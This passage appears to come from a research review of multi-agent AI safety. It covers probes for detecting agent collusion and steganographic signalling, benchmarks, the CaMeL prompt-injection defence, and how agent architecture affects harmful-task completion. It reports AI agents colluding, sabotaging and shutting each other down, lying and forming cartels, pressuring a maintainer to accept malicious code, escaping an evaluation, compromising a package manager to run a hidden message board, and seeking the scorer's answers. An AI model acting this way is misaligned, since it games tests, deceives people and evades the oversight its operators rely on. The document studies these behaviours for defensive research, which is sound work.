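| Transfer, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
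| Transfer, Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Transfer, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Transfer, GPT-OSS-20B (three tasks only) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

On each of the four models, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the hidden-signal task. The best method varied by model, however, so a defender would have to choose one before knowing which works. On GPT-OSS-20B, only Activation Alignment came close to a perfect score, but it was the weakest of the five methods on DeepSeek-R1.

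A method with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a tolerable false-alarm rate. On Transfer, with Llama, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 groups were colluding, it would raise 38 true alarms and about 99 false ones. On Stego, Activation Alignment caught every colluding game at the same nominal rate, but there were only 20 honest games. Zero false alarms in 20 games is compatible with a true rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is near 1%.

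Monitors that read only the conversation compare well with the probes once they are told what to look for. Cullen mentions in the university's article that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion, but in that test it had no description of the threat. Given one, it caught 19 of the 20 colluding games, with nine false alarms. With examples of similar games as well, it made no mistakes. With only the committee examples, the same kind of data the probes learned from, it caught 11 with no false alarms. The probes' advantage is that they needed no examples of this kind of collusion. A capable and well-informed monitor could read the hidden messages, which would not be possible with a perfectly secure scheme.

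Results were much weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a setting that other researchers designed, two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it to do so properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one of them approved the work anyway, and only two of those rounds contained reasoning that revealed collusion. Sorted Concatenation reached 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods that rely only on the probe's scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

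It is debatable whether this setting contained collusion. The paper's definition requires two or more colluding agents, and Rose and colleagues accept that some approvals may have been bad judgement rather than collusion. They also tried a setting modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but it produced only four positive examples in 1,152 runs, too few to support a conclusion.

The monitor must also have access to every agent's activations. A company has this access for agents it runs on open-weight models, and a developer has it for its own models. As with the steganographic gap, it would rarely be available in an open marketplace.

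### Instruction or decision

The activations at the end of a message depend on everything the agent has read, including its private instructions. In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do.

Rose and colleagues varied the names, wording and motives, and kept the collusion instruction out of the final prompt, which was identical for all four agents. As a control in the spirit of *Dead Salmons*, they also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. This helps rule out a chance fit, which is a risk because the training data came from only 36 colluding runs, with 72 colluders and 72 honest agents. Qwen's activations have 5,120 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling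 of 144 examples. The control can't show whether the collusion probe detects the instruction to collude or the decision to do so, because neither half of the honest agents had the instruction.

The paper's first version, from April 2026, proposed the missing test but left it for later. The test would add an agent that knows the scheme but is told not to take part. That version covered only Qwen3-32B, where the best method reached 0.84 on Transfer, and took the result as a sign that models might represent collusive intent in a somewhat universal way. It also found that the player who knew the code reacted differently from honest players to the same message (average scores of +0.29 and −1.41 over 39 hands). The latest version adds three models, the likelihood-ratio derivations and the tests on uninstructed collusion, and is more cautious about what the probes capture. Its list of limitations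 no longer mentions the test with an abstaining agent.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran a version of that test in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. Their benchmark of 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes includes agents that get the collusion instruction along with a note that they have decided to refuse. The NARCBench probe failed to separate these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A new probe trained on data that included refusers scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the note from the text. They acknowledge that part of the drop could come from giving the probe a kind of input that was not in its training data.

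They also object that NARCBench scores a group after it has voted, when the result reveals the colluders. In their data, a rule that looked only at the votes reached 0.99 but found nothing before the vote. This objection applies less clearly to the Oxford results. In the latest version, one appendix places the committee measurements in the three rounds of discussion before the vote, while another places them in the final phase.

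The Oxford data fit the main criticism fairly well. The methods that use only the probe's scores failed where there was no instruction for the probe to pick up. In the card games, detection on Qwen was almost perfect even though the colluders often carried out their plan badly. The correlation between the receiving player's bets and the information it was meant to get averaged only 0.42, and in some games it was negative. A detector that works equally well whether or not the signalling succeeds is probably responding more to the agents' instructions or intentions than to the signalling itself.

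Mohsin and Rahman also found signs of the decision. They gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to join in, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, but it detected only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also trained a collusive goal into some models, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on instructed agents still identified these models with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

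So far, the collusion work has illustrated this research direction's identifiability problem more than it has solved it. The original measurements fitted "this agent is colluding" and "this agent has read an instruction to collude" equally well, and telling the two apart required a new kind of agent. The probes avoid the bottleneck of human labelling because nobody has to interpret thousands of features, but for the same reason nobody knows exactly what they detect. A probe that detects collusion instructions could still help a company worried that someone has tampered with its agents' prompts, but it offers less protection against agents that start colluding on their own.

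Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark doesn't include the card game, where the Oxford probes did best. A student could add a player that knows the code but refuses to use it, then check whether the probes still flag collusion.

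## Cyber agents and the evaluation of agent groups

The reading lists for strategic cyber agents and multi-agent evaluation science consist mostly of work from 2025, and later developments have made parts of both outdated. The cyber list is longer. Its six works supply parts that a network attack or defense agent, or its designer, would need, but none of them trains such an agent.

### What a strategic cyber agent needs

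One aim in the University of Oxford's copy of the list is to develop agents that can plan over long periods while an opponent works against them. A defending agent might need to decide whether to cut off a server that an intruder has reached. With a good world model, it could predict which services would fail if it did and what the intruder would probably try next. The lab wants to combine optimisation, which searches for the plan with the best expected result, and formal proof that the plan stays within set limits.

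Long plans fail when one mistake spoils the steps after it. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith et al., 2024) trains three copies of a language model to catch each other's mistakes. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises the draft, and a refiner writes the final version. Training them together is difficult because a wrong final answer doesn't show which copy made the mistake.

The solution was to sample many versions of each step. For every training question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes three answers for each critique, which makes 27 answers. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A critique's value is the average score of the answers that follow it, and a draft's value is the average value of its critiques. If the three critiques of one draft lead to three, two and no correct answers, their values are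 1, 0.67 and 0, and the draft's value is 0.56. Anything above 0.5 counts as a good example, so this draft and its first two critiques qualify. All three models train on the good examples. The verifier and refiner also train on pairs of good and bad outputs, which teaches them to prefer the better one.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. "Voting" in the table means running the whole process three times and taking the most common answer.

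| Test (% correct) | One untrained model | Three untrained models, voting | Trained team, no voting | Trained team, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.25 | 87.00 | 83.50 | 90.50 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 74.50 | 79.00 | 77.50 | 81.50 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 49.50 | 53.50 | 52.25 | 57.25 |

Motwani and colleagues emphasise relative gains of 7% to 16% over a single model. The untrained team with voting is a fairer comparison because it uses as much computation at test time. The gain over that team is 2.5 to 3.75 percentage points, and results varied by about 1.5 to 4 points between runs. Without voting, the trained team did no better than an untrained team overall. The evidence is stronger on a harder variant of GSM8K, where the trained team scored 84.75% and the untrained team 75.25%. A model almost nine times as large scored 88.25%.

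*MALT* contains no security experiments. It suggests training verifiers as safety critics, or using teams of small trusted models to oversee a stronger one, but tests neither idea.

### Places to test and ways to contain

Live websites make poor test sites because their prices and layouts keep changing, and because an agent might buy something by mistake. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail, Airbnb and Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. They removed logins and the puzzles that keep bots out, and fixed all the data and dates so that the same action from the same starting point always has the same result. Researchers can also add slow connections or errors, which they couldn't do on somebody else's live site.

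For a task that changes something, such as booking a room, a program checks the changes in the site's stored data against a list of expected changes. For a question, a language model marks the answer against a rubric. Some tasks need both checks. In 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 14%.

Later scores look much higher, but they are hard to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page, *REAL*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%, on 233 items instead of the original 112 tasks. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet four times, with scores from 33.9% to 71.8%. Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from different tasks or a different set-up. The scoring is also imperfect. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, reused all 112 tasks but relied on the language-model judge, which the researchers considered more accurate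 than the check of stored data.

Testing an agent on copied websites protects other people during the test. Once in use, the agent has to read text written by strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. This is called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, proposes a system called CaMeL that limits what planted text can do. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model extracts facts from the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before each action.

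Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. A planted line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox would have no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that reads the email can't add one. A false account number could still get into the plan as data, so the policy has to restrict which accounts the agent may pay. This protection works without recognising the attack, but someone has to write a good policy.

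### How far cyber agents have come

The lab returned to long reasoning in 2026 with a paper by Motwani, Nichols, Schroeder de Witt (last author) and colleagues. *LongCoT* presents 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes a network of dependent steps that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Leading models can do each step on its own, so a wrong answer suggests difficulty sustaining the reasoning across many steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right and never corrects itself would complete 200 dependent steps without error only about 13% of the time.

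When LongCoT was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of its problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are a baseline. They are also weak evidence of hacking ability, because an agent on a network sees the result of each action and can try again, while a model working on a LongCoT problem gets no such feedback.

Recent incidents are better evidence of what cyber agents can do. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews several in the foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test. The model had pressured an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, and copies of it had used public code repositories to coordinate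 between test runs that should have been separate. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed that a hacking group was using several Claude agents for espionage, dividing the work so that each agent's part looked harmless.

It is less clear how much agents gain from working together. In a comparison by Anthropic, a coordinated swarm found about as many vulnerabilities in a program as agents that searched separate parts of it, using the same amount of computation. Anderson thinks coordination helps more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and can pass on what they learn.

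Given these incidents, another demonstration that an agent can break into a system would add little. A student could probably contribute more by working on defence or proofs of safe behaviour, both of which are already on the lab's list. The evaluation direction, which concerns predicting how a group of agents will behave before it is deployed, would also help defenders.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

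*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but get in each other's way, as when two agents editing the same file overwrite each other's work. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by fixing prices. The report also identifies conditions that make these failures more likely, such as agents knowing different things, being unable to make promises that others can trust, or forming networks through which one error spreads.

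These categories matter for evaluation because training that prevents one failure can cause another. Anderson gives two examples. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, which would help prevent miscoordination but make collusion easier. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. When Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared.

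In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a codebase but had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage. A benchmark that measured only how well agents resist manipulation could have missed this behavior. According to Anderson, Vending Bench Arena is almost the only multi-agent test in the documents that AI companies publish with new models. Anthropic's document for Opus 5 adds a few basic ones.

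### What changes when one agent becomes several

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which Schroeder de Witt co-wrote, is the lab's most detailed evaluation so far and came after the lab drew up the reading list. It tests whether the way agents are organised affects their willingness to carry out a harmful request. The paper adapts three existing single-agent tests: BrowserART for web browsing, RedCode-Gen for writing code and OS-Harm for using a desktop computer. The researchers kept the harmful requests the same and changed only how the agents were organised.

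In the simplest groups, a planner hands the work to one executor. The planner may give a general goal or a detailed plan, or it may choose each of the executor's actions after seeing the result of the last. Other groups have two to four specialists with different tools, so one might click while another types. The specialists can communicate through the planner (a star), in a fixed order (a chain) or directly with each other (a mesh). The agents can have private memory, access to their own earlier reasoning, or a full shared record. There are 13 configurations, including the single agent.

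The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in each. "Ordinary tasks" are legitimate requests, included to measure how useful the system remains.

| Configuration | Browser: harmful tasks | Browser: ordinary tasks | Code: harmful tasks | Code: ordinary tasks | Desktop: harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, general goal | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
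| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, stepwise | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Star of four, own reasoning | 32.0% | 95.2% | 21.2% | 44.0% | 13.6% |
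| Star of four, shared memory | 33.0% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |
| Mesh of four, own reasoning | 11.0% | 85.7% | 19.4% | 60.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four, shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 18.2% |

The group completed more harmful tasks than a single agent in 27 of the 36 comparisons. In the browser tests, the two-specialist group completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent and was also slightly better at ordinary ones, so a developer couldn't have learned this from a test of usefulness. The same model refused far more often when it worked alone, which is direct evidence that security can be non-compositional.

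On the browser, however, all three planner-and-executor pairs were safer than the single agent. The fall from 10% to 3% is a difference of only seven tasks, and chance may explain some of it. A mesh with shared memory completed 8% of harmful browser tasks and 97.6% of ordinary ones, both slightly better than the single agent's results, but the same arrangement had the highest rate of harm on the desktop. Stepwise control was the safest arrangement on the browser, but with it the coding system's rate of harm was more than twice the single agent's.

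Hagag and colleagues suggest that whether a group refuses a harmful request depends largely on how many agents can see the whole request. A specialist in a star sees only its own instruction, which may look innocent, whereas every agent in a mesh can see the goal and refuse. In the coding chain, the request passes through design, coding, review and then testing, so by the later stages it resembles an ordinary specification. The chain refused only 8% of harmful requests at the planning stage. This explanation is plausible, but it was developed after the results were known. Dividing the work also changed which agents held which tools, so the experiment can't isolate visibility as the cause.

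The smaller differences should be treated with caution. The desktop test has 44 harmful tasks, so each task is worth 2.3 percentage points. Language models judged the outcomes, and a late check of a tenth of the remaining logs found discrepancies in 7% of those checked. The researchers corrected these, but similar errors in the unchecked logs could account for differences of a few points.

The team ran five other models on the browser tasks. The least resistant ones followed GPT-4o's pattern. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate on harmful tasks rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's rose from 27% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 1% to 7%. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, never completed more than 3% of harmful browser tasks, and it refused nearly everything in the coding test.

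Better safety training therefore seems to help a great deal, but counting only completed tasks can understate the remaining problem. When GPT-5.4 gave an executor a detailed plan on the browser, in 25% of tasks the pair took at least one harmful action without finishing, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4 alone. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone, 15.9% when a planner delegated to one executor, and 6.8% with four specialists.

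The single-agent baseline makes these results more informative than a report that a group of agents misbehaved. *SoK*, which reviews 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes failures that interaction causes or worsens from those that come from a group's individual members. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the interaction and checking whether the failure persists. NARCBench, the collusion benchmark, mainly tests whether a detector still works on unfamiliar tasks, whereas Hagag and colleagues measure how a group's behaviour changes with its structure.

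However, they studied only malicious users. CaMeL deals with the opposite case, an honest user and hostile data, and defends by keeping the planning model away from that data. Dividing work between models can thus protect against planted instructions while making a malicious user's request harder to recognise. It is an open question which effect would dominate in a system that faces both threats, and a student could test this with existing benchmarks.

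### The Hugging Face incident as a test

All of these experiments took place in controlled settings, over channels the researchers had chosen. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in a controlled setting, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, but the agents got out and built their own channel. METR's investigation, published in August, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, while Anderson, writing on the day METR reported, described the aim as getting the answers to the evaluation.

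OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation, so it was not watching the agents' board, though the board was detectable. The agents had compromised an internal package manager, a store of software components, and wrote to each other in the names of files inside it. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Nothing suggests that they disguised their messages as ordinary text, and Anderson mentions such steganography only as a future risk. That risk could grow if companies train agents in ways that reward them for getting past a monitor.

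As a test of sim-to-real transfer, the incident shows that an evaluation can rest on a false assumption about its set-up. OpenAI meant to measure agents working alone. Once the agents shared methods of attack, their results were no longer independent, and a score from one run partly reflected what other agents had discovered. Some agents also decided, in their recorded reasoning, to carry on because others were doing so, which a test of an isolated agent could not have revealed.

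The incident can't show how often deployed agents would do the same, because OpenAI had turned off monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse cyber tasks. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it led others to misbehave. The incident is also hard to compare with the 13 configurations that Hagag and colleagues tested, because the researchers decided which agents could talk to each other and a user supplied the harmful goal, whereas in July the agents decided both themselves.

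Schroeder de Witt discussed the case in an interview with Turkey's Anadolu Agency (Çakır and Karahacıoğlu, *Oxfordlu akademisyen, Hugging Face ihlalinde yapay zeka güvenliğine dair kanıt yok dedi*). He said the agents' cooperation shows only that they had found that posting messages and replying served their goals, not that they are conscious. He also pointed out that most safety methods are developed and tested on single models, and that there is much less evidence about whether their effects carry over to groups.

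Some of the agents recognised that the attack might be unauthorised, but they took another agent's "go" as permission. Schroeder de Witt suggested that the agents may have learned from human writing to follow their peers, though he stressed that this was only one possible explanation. For high-risk uses, he wants agents to have limited authority and to obtain meaningful human approval when the consequences are serious enough to require it.
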